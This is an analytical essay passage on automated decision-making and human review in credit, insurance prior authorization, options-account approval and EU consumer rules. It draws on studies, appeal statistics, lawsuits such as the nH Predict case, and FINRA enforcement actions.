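During the pandemic, people could learn things that were not in any model's training data. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied this period using records of American car loans. At some lenders, the share of loans that software approves on its own jumps at certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are otherwise much alike, so Khoei could compare automated and human approval almost as if borrowers had been randomly assigned to them. Default rates did not differ significantly before the pandemic,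 but after it began, loans approved by software defaulted more often than those approved by people.

Khoei attributes this to the underwriters' knowledge of current events. They could anticipate layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit, and discount credit scores that payment holidays had inflated. They also approved smaller loans over shorter terms, so the extra information mostly made them stricter. The study is good evidence that people can use facts a model lacks, but those facts concerned the whole economy and counted against applicants. People who are good at noticing such facts are not necessarily good at judging extenuating circumstances, which concern one applicant and count in her favour.

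Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) studied the relaxation of a rule that required people to underwrite certain risky mortgages. According to Khoei's summary, high-risk borrowers gained wider access to credit, and the probability of default did not rise. If so, the underwriters had been rejecting borrowers who were no more likely to default than those they approved. They probably did not do so for lack of information, since mortgage underwriters can normally ask for documents and explanations. The result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that people are more forgiving than software. However, the study covered underwriters who checked every loan of a given type, not reviewers who heard from applicants with something to add.

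Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested an arrangement closer to an appeal, a field experiment in which lenders could adjust a machine's recommendation. Jansen and colleagues, whose own results favour the machine, describe the finding as an incremental improvement from human discretion. For adjustments to help, at least some of the lenders must have had useful information that the machine had not used, or better judgment about what they saw. But a lender's results can improve because staff catch bad risks or because they approve good ones that would have been refused, and only the second would help a refused borrower.

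Much of what people add may also be routine. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans for which an algorithm proposed a risk rating and a manager set the final one. The managers' ratings differed substantially from the algorithm's, yet fairly simple machine learning models could predict the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy. Some of the changes compensated for a scorecard that adjusted too little for differences between industries, and a lender could build that correction into the scorecard. The study also found a good deal of idiosyncratic discretion, which might reflect knowledge of the borrower or just the manager's taste.

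Whether a borrower's explanation helps may depend on how busy the loan officer is. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, studied a large American credit union whose loan officers could use soft information, meaning knowledge about a borrower that doesn't fit a standard numerical field. Using it led to worse loans when the officers were busy. An explanation of an old default is soft information, and a bank that gave its reviewers a few minutes per case would create the conditions in which the credit union's officers did badly.

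Language models could change this division of labour because, unlike a scorecard, they can read a borrower's letter. Human expertise may remain valuable for information that is hard to codify, but *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a study of small-business lending, describes the earlier evidence for this as only suggestive. A letter about a hospital stay is much easier to codify once software can extract the dates, the cause and the lost income. The software would still need the documents that Fannie Mae demands, since a borrower can invent a hospital stay as easily for a machine as for an underwriter. For a rare illness, the model would also have as few past cases to learn from as a scorecard does.

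## Missed circumstances in insurance decisions

Many US states have an insurance rule similar to Fannie Mae's rule on extenuating circumstances. Insurers that use credit scores must make exceptions for customers whose credit suffered because of events such as a serious illness. Health insurance has no rule as directly about extenuating circumstances, but it has far more data, because the US government collects figures on how many denials patients appeal and how many of those insurers reverse.

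### Exceptions for extraordinary life circumstances

Most of these state laws follow a model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers that drafts bills for its members to take home. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025) applies to personal policies such as car and home insurance. It lists the "extraordinary life circumstances" that can earn a customer an exception:

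- a catastrophe that the federal or state government has declared
- serious illness or injury, either the customer's own or a close relative's
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or an involuntary interruption of alimony or support payments
- identity theft
- the involuntary loss of a job for three months or more
- military deployment overseas
- any other event that the insurer chooses to accept.

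The customer must ask in writing, and the event must have directly affected her credit information. The insurer may require documents that it can independently verify, and may require her to ask within 60 days of applying or renewing. It must answer within 30 days of receiving enough evidence. If it grants an exception, it can lower her price, move her to a better tier or waive an underwriting rule. The exception must be "reasonable", but under the act the insurer decides how large it is.

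This was originally a suggestion in a drafting note. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported that NCOIL moved it into the body of the act in July 2009, partly because of the economic crisis, to make insurers grant exceptions. Iowa enacted such a requirement in 2010, and Suggested State Legislation's *Extraordinary Circumstances Affecting Credit and Insurance Rates* offers Iowa's text for other states to copy. Washington's legislators were still considering one in 2021, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report* (2021). The Louisiana Department of Insurance says 28 states have adopted the model act in some form. But 26 had already done so when NCOIL made the change, so the total does not show how many states require exceptions.

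Fannie Mae's rule is harder to satisfy in that it requires a nonrecurring event and the borrower must have rebuilt her credit since. Under the model act, a man whose illness is getting worse can qualify as easily as one who has recovered. The act also applies whether or not people whose credit suffered through illness make fewer insurance claims than others with the same score, which an insurer would need to know to set an accurate price. Legislators seem to have cared at least as much about fairness as about prediction.

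The woman with the coerced debt would have a weak claim. She was not married to her partner, and she took out the loan herself, which makes it hard to call identity theft. She would have to rely on the last item in the list, which gives her no entitlement. If her partner had forged her signature, she could have asked for an exception for identity theft.

A customer whose credit file is wrong may have a simpler route. The Alaska Department of Commerce says customers there can ask for reconsideration while they dispute an entry. If the dispute is still open, the insurer must reassess the policy without using credit information. A customer whose bad record is accurate but excusable has to prove the excuse first.

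The model act does not require insurers to report how many customers ask for an exception or how many get one. State regulators sometimes collect related figures. NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a chart from the association of state insurance regulators, includes a bulletin with a form for reporting how many premiums rose or fell because of credit scoring. A regulator could use that form to learn how many customers pay more because of their credit, but not how many of them had been ill or lost a job.

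### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities. More than half of its members now have private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. The government pays these insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, so they keep more when they pay for less care. Nearly every member needs prior authorization for some services, usually the expensive ones.

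The most recent year with figures for both appeals and reversals is 2024. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials in full or in part.

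It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But the 80.7% describes only the cases that somebody appealed. As a share of all denials, the reversals come to

0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%,

or about 380,000 of the 4.1 million. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, so nobody knows how those appeals would have ended. If the insurers would have upheld every one, the 9.3% would be the whole total. If they would have reversed every one, the total would be 9.3% + 88.5% = 97.8%.

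More generally, if *a* is the appeal rate and *r* the reversal rate, the share of denials that would have been reversed if everyone had appealed lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The table applies these bounds to other figures from KFF and the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Two rows cover hospitals for patients who need intensive rehabilitation or have several serious conditions.

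| Type of denial | Appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Lowest possible share of all denials | Highest possible share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, rehabilitation hospitals | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
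| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

These ranges are too wide to support many conclusions, and narrowing them without new data requires an assumption. People plausibly appeal their stronger cases. If so, the unappealed denials would have been reversed no more often than the appealed ones, which lowers the top of the range for all services from 97.8% to 80.7%. If the unappealed denials would have been reversed half as often as the appealed ones, the total would be 45%.

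The trend in appeals suggests that many unappealed cases could have been won. Between 2019 and 2024, the appeal rate rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year. If people had been appealing only the strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the insurers' rules and the mix of denied services also changed.

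More recent figures leave out the appeal rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The figure was 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. If the Medicare Advantage appeal rate had stayed at 11.5%, the range for 2025 would be 7.7% to 96.2%.

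The 2025 figure of 67% covers six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's membership instead of by its number of appeals. The fall from 80.7% therefore does not mean that insurers became stricter.

### What a reversal can mean

A reversal might mean that the insurer had missed an extenuating circumstance, such as the patient's past allergic reaction to a cheaper drug. But reversal rates also include denials that involved no such circumstance, such as when the doctor's office forgot to attach a scan that the insurer requires from everyone. KFF offers missing documents as one explanation for the high reversal rates.

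Insurers may also reverse denials they still think are right. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that losing there harms the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals can therefore deny freely and reverse the denials that people appeal. Medicaid and marketplace plans face no automatic outside review, and their reversal rates are lower.

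In 2022, the inspector general had reviewers examine a sample of denials from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them, which avoided the problem of selective appeals. About 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so Medicare itself would probably have approved them.

In 2019, people appealed roughly 75 of every 1,000 denials, and insurers reversed at least 60 of those. The reviewers' estimate implies that roughly 130 of the 1,000 met the coverage rules. If those 130 included all the reversed denials, then at most 70 of the other 940 were wrong, or about 7%. Most denials could therefore have been correct under the rules, even though insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed.

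The 13% estimate also misses circumstances that were never recorded, because the reviewers worked from case files. If nobody had written down that a patient lived alone and could not climb her own stairs, the reviewers would have judged the denial correct, though an appeal could have brought those facts out. The estimate measures only how well insurers applied the rules to the information in the file, while an appeal is also meant to bring out missing information.

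In some of the denials in the review, insurers seem to have missed the patient's circumstances. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) describes a patient recovering from a skin infection and pressure ulcers who could not walk or manage daily activities. The insurer refused a transfer from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, arguing that care at home would be enough, but later reversed the decision. An insurer also reversed a denial in which it had used the wrong taxpayer identification number. The causes of improper denials that APTA lists include demands for unnecessary documents and errors in both manual and computerised review.

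People made some of these errors, so denial figures are a poor measure of what AI does. The federal figures combine denials by people with those influenced by software, and some states require a clinician to make the decision. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of commercial insurers said they used AI tools, but reports that insurers have consistently denied using AI to refuse prior authorization. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report to the health secretary how many requests they approved or denied with such technology, and the secretary to publish the figures.

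HHS OIG's newer report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), comes closer to comparing companies. It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients go for nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. naviHealth, a contractor that uses an algorithm and is owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all requests and denied 14% of those it handled. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%.

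Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. The rate for all 19 insurers was 95%. NaviHealth issued more than half of the denials, so if patients appealed its denials about as often as others, the reversal rate for everyone else was around 92%. Denials by other companies were therefore overturned on appeal almost as often, whether those companies relied on software or on staff.

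Insurers denied 40% of nursing-home residents' requests, compared with 11% of everyone else's. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026), from LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, gives some insurers' reasons. Some thought that residents could return to their nursing home and have occasional treatment there. Others suggested that people with such severe conditions might be unable to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. That may well be true of many residents, but an insurer's doctor can apply it to all of them as easily as an algorithm can, and so miss a resident who is alert and determined to walk again.

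According to LeadingAge, the inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files in depth. Unlike reversal rates, this review could help distinguish cases of missing paperwork from cases of missed circumstances.

### nH Predict and Cigna's bulk denials

The algorithm that naviHealth uses, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Like a credit score, this estimate is a group average. A man who lives alone up three flights of stairs may need a longer stay than the average for people of his age with his injury, but the estimate will not reflect this unless the data include his living arrangements.

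In November 2023 the family of Gene Lokken sued UnitedHealth Group over its use of nH Predict. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle. His plan stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from this lawsuit, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, written by a critic of the industry. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

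Even if both allegations are true, they are weak evidence of the tool's accuracy. Of 10,000 denials, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18, so the share that would have been reversed if everyone had appealed could lie anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. The inspector general's 97% does not confirm the allegation, because it concerns requests to enter a nursing facility. Lokken's insurer had been paying for his stay and then stopped, and LeadingAge notes that the inspector general did not study requests to continue care.

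HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target allegedly risked discipline. Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients with an average projected stay of 17 days. The projections total 850 days, so the target allows a difference of 8.5 days across the whole group. If one patient needs nine extra days because of an infection, the coordinator misses the target unless other patients leave earlier than projected. An employee who noticed an extenuating circumstance would therefore have a strong reason to ignore it.

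UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's, as quoted in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool does not make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said that it is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) likewise describes care coordinators as the people who use nH Predict.

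The courts have not decided who is right. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed some of the claims but let two continue. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that both rest on the insurer's contracts with its members. The plaintiffs say the company told members that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, and did not mention AI. The court could rule for them because UnitedHealth broke that promise, without finding that the algorithm's estimates were bad.

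On 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) addressed what UnitedHealth must disclose. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, this includes how the company built the tool and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for arguing that the case should become a class action on behalf of other members. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

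Cigna is being sued over a system called PxDx. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is accurate, a doctor formally made each decision but could not have opened the patient's notes, and so would have missed any unusual fact in them.

A 2024 US Senate investigation found that between 2019 and 2022 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied requests for care after a hospital stay at substantially higher rates than requests for other services, according to KFF. A high denial rate is a reason to look more closely, especially where insurers are automating their reviews, but it could also reflect the high price of this care. A stay in a long-term care hospital costs traditional Medicare about $43,000 on average.

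### The first year of the WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Doctors there must now request approval for 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies assess the requests with AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

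The pilot has produced a well-documented example of a missed fact. CBS News reports that James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the spinal procedure and cited numbness as the reason. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection for a patient and received a denial about the middle of the back. The doctors suspect that the AI invented or garbled information. The head of Humata Health, the company responsible for the pilot in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any such errors. A tired human reviewer could also misread a file this way.

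Figures from Texas suggest how much difference a human check can make. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that about 62% of requests in the state were approved at first, and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed (22 of every 38). The software was not necessarily wrong about those requests, because a system of this kind may simply refer every request it cannot approve with confidence to a physician. Patients did not have to ask for the review, so it is an example of human oversight rather than an appeal.

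In other states the early results are harder to interpret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained government records through a lawsuit (EFF, 2026). They show that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them denied more than it approved. But Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told officials before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, so Ohio's approval rate from that period would not show how well AI assesses patients.

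Under the payment rules from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the companies also earn money for denials that nobody later overturns. This gives them some reason to avoid mistakes, but only those that a doctor will challenge. EFF found that a poor quality score would cut their payments by only 5% to 10%.

Denials are unusually hard to challenge in this pilot. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim for it. She can resubmit the request with better evidence, but to appeal she must risk not being paid for the service. Many will not take that risk, so a low appeal rate in WISeR would be weak evidence that doctors accept the denials.

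The pilot has reduced the use of care. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said the study could not yet establish whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Part of the drop may have come from doctors who never sent a request because they expected a refusal or a long wait.

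Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot in the summer of 2026 and lost on a party-line vote. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that Medicare intends to add services and an exemption for doctors who reliably follow the rules.

### Who appeals

Huq predicted that money, knowledge and social class would determine who appeals. The federal data on Medicare Advantage cannot test this, because insurers submit only totals for each contract, with no information about the patients. Appeal rates do vary widely between insurers. In 2024, people appealed 19.9% of CVS Health's denials but only 1.6% of Kaiser's. Kaiser mostly runs its own hospitals and works with its own doctors, who may settle disagreements before a formal appeal or be reluctant to challenge the organisation they work with.

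Among the three kinds of post-hospital care, appeals were more common when the care was more expensive. The appeal rate was 18% for skilled nursing facilities (where an average stay costs traditional Medicare about $16,000), 31% for rehabilitation hospitals ($24,000) and 36% for long-term care hospitals ($43,000). Three figures are too few to establish a rule, and these patients also differ in how ill they are. But the pattern would make sense if hospitals and care providers, which can appeal on a patient's behalf, put more effort into cases where they stand to lose more income. A patient who needs something cheap may not get this help. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport but 1.5% of those for medical equipment and supplies, even though almost two-thirds of the equipment appeals succeeded.

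Patients who could appeal often find the process too hard. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* draws on calls to the group's helpline, nearly a third of which concern denials. Some callers don't know how to begin, and others struggle with confusing letters or can't wait for an answer. Those who appealed a nursing-facility denial waited about six days on average, and 17% waited ten days or more, often in a hospital bed. The group probably hears less from people who are too confused or too ill to look for a helpline.

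Other patients give up before there is any denial to appeal. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours every three months for an injection in his spine. CBS News reports that after WISeR began, he had to make an extra trip, and his clinic then asked him to come in again just to fill out a form about how he felt. He hasn't gone and is thinking of getting treated in Kansas.

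## Automated approval for risky financial products

When software approves a broker's customer for a risky product, he may not notice a bad decision, because he got what he asked for. The software may have missed a fact about him that should have made the decision less favourable. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment, by contrast, knows that the decision went against her, even if she never appeals.

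Suppose a man has lost his job and most of his savings. He applies through a phone app to trade options, hoping to win the money back. He truthfully states that he has never traded them, and the software rejects his application. That evening he applies again, claims three years' experience, and the software approves him within seconds.

An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a set date. If the man pays $300 for the right to buy 100 shares at $105 each, and the price never gets that high, he loses the $300. Selling options can be far more dangerous. If he sells that option for $300 without owning the shares, and the price rises to $150, he has to buy 100 shares for $15,000 and hand them over for $10,500, so he loses $4,200 after counting the $300 he received. Options are a common kind of leveraged product, which exposes customers to gains and losses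 on a larger sum than they put up.

When someone applies to trade options, a job loss is an aggravating circumstance rather than an extenuating one, because it makes a losing trade more likely to ruin him. He also has a motive to hide it and may want the broker to learn as little as possible about him, whereas a borrower who appeals wants the bank to know why she defaulted.

### How an automated check works

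Rule 2360 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) requires American brokers to look into a customer's situation before they approve an account for options trading. FINRA is a not-for-profit body that regulates brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Ameritrade agreed to pay $600K to resolve FINRA's flawed automated approval* (2024), brokers must establish the essential facts about the customer, including age, income and net worth.

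An automated system collects these facts on a form. In a consent order against the trading app Robinhood, the Tennessee Securities Division lists questions about employment, income, savings, tolerance for risk, investment experience and investment objective. The software compares the answers with the broker's thresholds. A broker might require a year's experience and refuse anyone whose aim is to preserve their capital.

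Inconsistent answers get through when the software compares each one with its threshold but not with the others. A 20-year-old who claims ten years of options trading passes a one-year experience test, although the claim is hard to believe at that age. The software can also ignore earlier applications, as it did with the man whose claimed experience rose by three years in one afternoon. The Tennessee order found that Robinhood customers whom the algorithm had refused could resubmit the form with different answers and get approval, and that no staff helped to verify applicants' self-reported information.

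The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, requires two checks. A suitability assessment applies when a firm gives personal advice or manages a client's portfolio, and it covers the client's objectives, finances and tolerance for loss. An appropriateness assessment applies when clients choose complex products for themselves, and it covers only whether they have the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If clients fall short, the firm must warn them, but it can let them go ahead. A former options trader who has just lost his job could answer honestly and pass the appropriateness assessment, because it does not cover his income.

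In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, asked firms and consumer groups how well these checks work, and received 96 responses. ESMA's *Report on Call for Evidence on the retail investor journey* (2026) describes broad support for the appropriateness test but also several weaknesses. Applicants may correctly answer a question about a margin call (a broker's demand for more money when trades lose value) without understanding the overall risks. Many firms offer educational tools at sign-up, but some of the tools seem designed mainly to qualify more people for the firm's products.

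Consumer groups also worry about newer services that round up card payments and invest the difference, because it is unclear which rules protect the customer. One association pointed out that people with an overdraft, which may cost 10% or more in interest, would do better to pay it off. The bank that provides the overdraft already has a record of it, so a simple rule could detect it.

Clients' answers also go out of date, and ESMA's guidelines do not set how often a firm must update the information it uses for an appropriateness test. For suitability assessments, firms want to update a client's profile only when they notice a significant change or the client asks. Under that approach, a client who lost his job would have to tell the firm or rely on it to notice.

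### FINRA's case against Robinhood

In June 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest, the largest financial penalty in the regulator's history. Robinhood had offered options since December 2017. It relied on algorithms, known internally as "option account approval bots", to decide who could trade them, with only limited oversight by senior staff. FINRA found that the bots often approved people based on inconsistent or illogical information. Thousands of customers got access despite failing to meet the firm's own criteria or having warning signs in their accounts. Robinhood accepted the findings without admitting or denying the charges.

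It is hard to tell from the size of the penalty how seriously FINRA took the approvals, because the case also covered misleading information, system failures and unreported complaints. Of the $12.6 million in compensation, more than $7 million was for customers whom Robinhood had misinformed and more than $5 million was for those affected by outages. At most a small part was for people whose only complaint was that Robinhood should not have approved them.

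A Robinhood customer died by suicide in June 2020, leaving a note that showed confusion about borrowing on his account. FINRA found that Robinhood had shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance. The company responded that month with *Commitments to Improving our Options Offering* (2020), which said it was considering stricter eligibility criteria and more education for customers seeking access to more advanced options trades.

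A complaint from the Massachusetts Securities Division (2020) alleged that about 68% of the Massachusetts customers whom Robinhood had approved for options reported no or limited investment experience. Those with limited experience may have met Robinhood's criteria, so the figure does not show that 68% of the approvals were wrong. Financial Planning's *Robinhood's lucrative options-trading platform attracts mounting scrutiny* reports that the state also accused the firm of breaking its own policy by approving people with no experience. Robinhood replied that the regulator had misunderstood its criteria.

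### Contradictions that other brokers missed

ThinkAdvisor's *TD Ameritrade Hit With $600K FINRA Fine Over Options Trading Approvals* (2024) reports a case similar to Robinhood's, in which TD Ameritrade's automated system failed to detect customers who contradicted themselves about their trading experience. The failures continued until October 2022, more than a year after the Robinhood penalty.

Supervisory failures on options approvals at Interactive Brokers lasted until December 2024, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $650k fine on Interactive Brokers*. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures on Options Approvals* reports that customers could qualify by passing an exam or by claiming enough years of experience, and that they could change their profile repeatedly. The firm automatically approved hundreds of customers who had increased their claimed experience by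 more than two years within twelve months. One customer's answers ranged from one year of experience to more than ten.

The software could have caught these cases by subtracting the old answer from the new one, because nobody can gain more than a year's experience in a year. An undisclosed job loss is much harder to catch, because the applicant's new answers can still be consistent with the old ones.

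FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options* reports that software at Fidelity screened each online application, and a principal, a senior employee with supervisory responsibility, then approved or refused it. Even with this human review, the firm approved customers who did not meet its criteria between 2017 and 2022, and it agreed to pay $900,000. If principals see only the latest form, they are no more able than the software to notice that an applicant gave different answers the week before.

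None of these cases shows how many approvals led to serious losses. FINRA tested whether brokers had followed their own criteria and investigated warning signs, and some of the customers approved despite these failures may have traded sensibly. FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report, but the failures at these brokers involved much simpler software.

### The EU right to reach a person

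Since 19 June 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) has required EU firms that sell financial services at a distance, for example through a website or an app, to offer human intervention in some cases. If the firm uses online tools such as chatbots or robo-advice, customers can ask to deal with a person before agreeing to the contract. The directive's preamble adds that this should be free and available during the firm's business hours.

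After the customer has signed, the right applies only "in justified cases". The preamble's examples are a renewal, major difficulties for the customer and a need for further explanation of the terms. Austria was not ready on time. Mondaq (2026) reported in June that it had not yet formally passed the part of its law that contains this right.

According to a European Parliament summary, the right is meant to help customers understand how the contract would affect their finances. The employee does not have to investigate the customer's circumstances or reconsider a refusal, and the directive does not give borrowers the kind of review that the Consumer Credit Directive does. The right also applies only if the customer asks to use it, which the man with the invented experience is unlikely to do.

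Someone who wants to trade options may not have a right to human intervention. In the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, that right is part of an article on adequate explanations, and the whole article does not apply where another EU law has its own explanation rules for a particular service. The preamble names MiFID II, which covers options and most other leveraged investments, as one of these laws. The preamble also gives robo-advice as an example of a tool that should trigger the right, even though robo-advice on investments normally comes under MiFID II. A customer could rely on that example in court, but the article's wording favours the firm.

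Even if the right applied, the directive has other limits. When a customer signs an initial agreement and then makes a series of transactions under it, the directive covers only the agreement, so he could not demand to speak to someone before each trade. He also could not rely on the directive's 14-day right to withdraw from a contract, because that right excludes options, futures, foreign exchange and other products whose price depends on the market. The exclusion is reasonable, since customers could otherwise wait two weeks and cancel whichever trades had lost money.

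The directive's rules on manipulative design may protect him more, because they don't exempt services covered by MiFID II. Countries must act against at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence than others, asking again after the customer has chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. An app that kept urging a hesitant customer to add options trading when he opened his account could break the law, depending on which practices the country picks.

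### Why an appeal comes too late

If a broker wrongly refuses someone, she knows about the refusal, has a reason to challenge it and can usually start trading later if she wins. If the broker wrongly approves someone, nobody has a reason to complain until the money is lost. The customer could then seek compensation, for instance through FINRA's forum for disputes between investors and brokers, but he would have to explain why he lied on the form. A regulator can also fine the broker, usually years later.

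Appeals can make wrongful approvals more common. If a broker judges its test questions by the complaints it receives, it will hear from competent traders who failed, but from almost nobody who passed and should have failed. Each change it makes in response will make the test easier. The broker also earns more when more people trade, so it has little reason to suspect that the complaints are one-sided.

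Brokers therefore have to catch wrongful approvals before the customer can trade. Software could compare a new application with the customer's earlier ones, and staff could ask for evidence when the answers conflict. Brokers would need to keep records of refusals to do this. For a long period, Interactive Brokers notified rejected customers through a pop-up or an error message and kept no record of whom it had refused or when, which would also have made it hard to review a wrongful refusal.

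### What extra checks cost competent customers

Firms reply that every extra question discourages people who know what they are doing. In the ESMA consultation, firms and trade associations usually called the current rules too paternalistic, with too many checks and risk warnings, and argued that this keeps people out of investments that could make them better off. Many wanted a new category of "semi-professional" clients, with less strict entry requirements than retail customers now face when they ask for professional status.

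American firms have resisted wider duties too. In a letter to an association of state securities regulators, Robinhood (2023) opposed a proposal that it said would apply a best-interest standard to many dealings with customers who make their own investment decisions. It argued that the proposal conflicted with the long-standing federal definition of a recommendation. A broker that had to act in the best interest of everyone who picked their own trades might well stop offering riskier products to people who understood them.

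Consumer groups also think the EU rules strike the wrong balance, but they told ESMA the problem is that firms and supervisors often treat the safeguards as procedures, with little connection to what happens to investors. The enforcement cases against American brokers support this complaint, since the customers answered the questions and the brokers made poor use of the answers. Respondents of all kinds also said the appropriateness test was not a significant barrier to investing, which weakens the argument that this check shuts people out.

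How much a consistency check harms competent customers depends on what the broker does after it flags them. Suppose 1,000 people pass a broker's questionnaire, and 50 of them have hidden something that makes options dangerous for them. The check flags 40 of the 50 and 60 of the other 950. Rejecting everyone it flags would shut out more competent customers than endangered ones. But if an employee contacts all 100 and asks for a payslip or a statement from another broker, most of the 60 could start trading after a short delay, and any the employee wrongly refused could appeal. At €40 each, the reviews cost €4,000. If the employee stops all 40 endangered customers, the check is worth having as long as it saves them more than €100 each on average.

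This kind of check adds no questions for the 900 people whose answers raise no concern. A simpler questionnaire for everybody, by contrast, could remove the answers that a consistency check needs. ESMA (2026) plans to simplify suitability and appropriateness assessments. Several respondents, including consumer groups, want a lighter suitability assessment for simple products, with less detail about the client's circumstances. That may be reasonable for a basic investment fund, but for leveraged products it would make a lost job even easier to miss.

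## Risk scores and mitigation in sentencing

A defendant can present mitigation to the judge before sentencing, but a risk score may change how much weight the judge gives it. The *Online Appendix* to Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) study of Virginia's courts lists 27 American states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it.

### When a judge must consider mitigation

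The Wisconsin Supreme Court lists four aims of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping the offender away from the public. Mitigation can be relevant to any of them. Youth, acting under threat or playing a minor role, such as keeping watch while others stole, can reduce an offender's blame. Remorse may suggest that the offender will respond to treatment.

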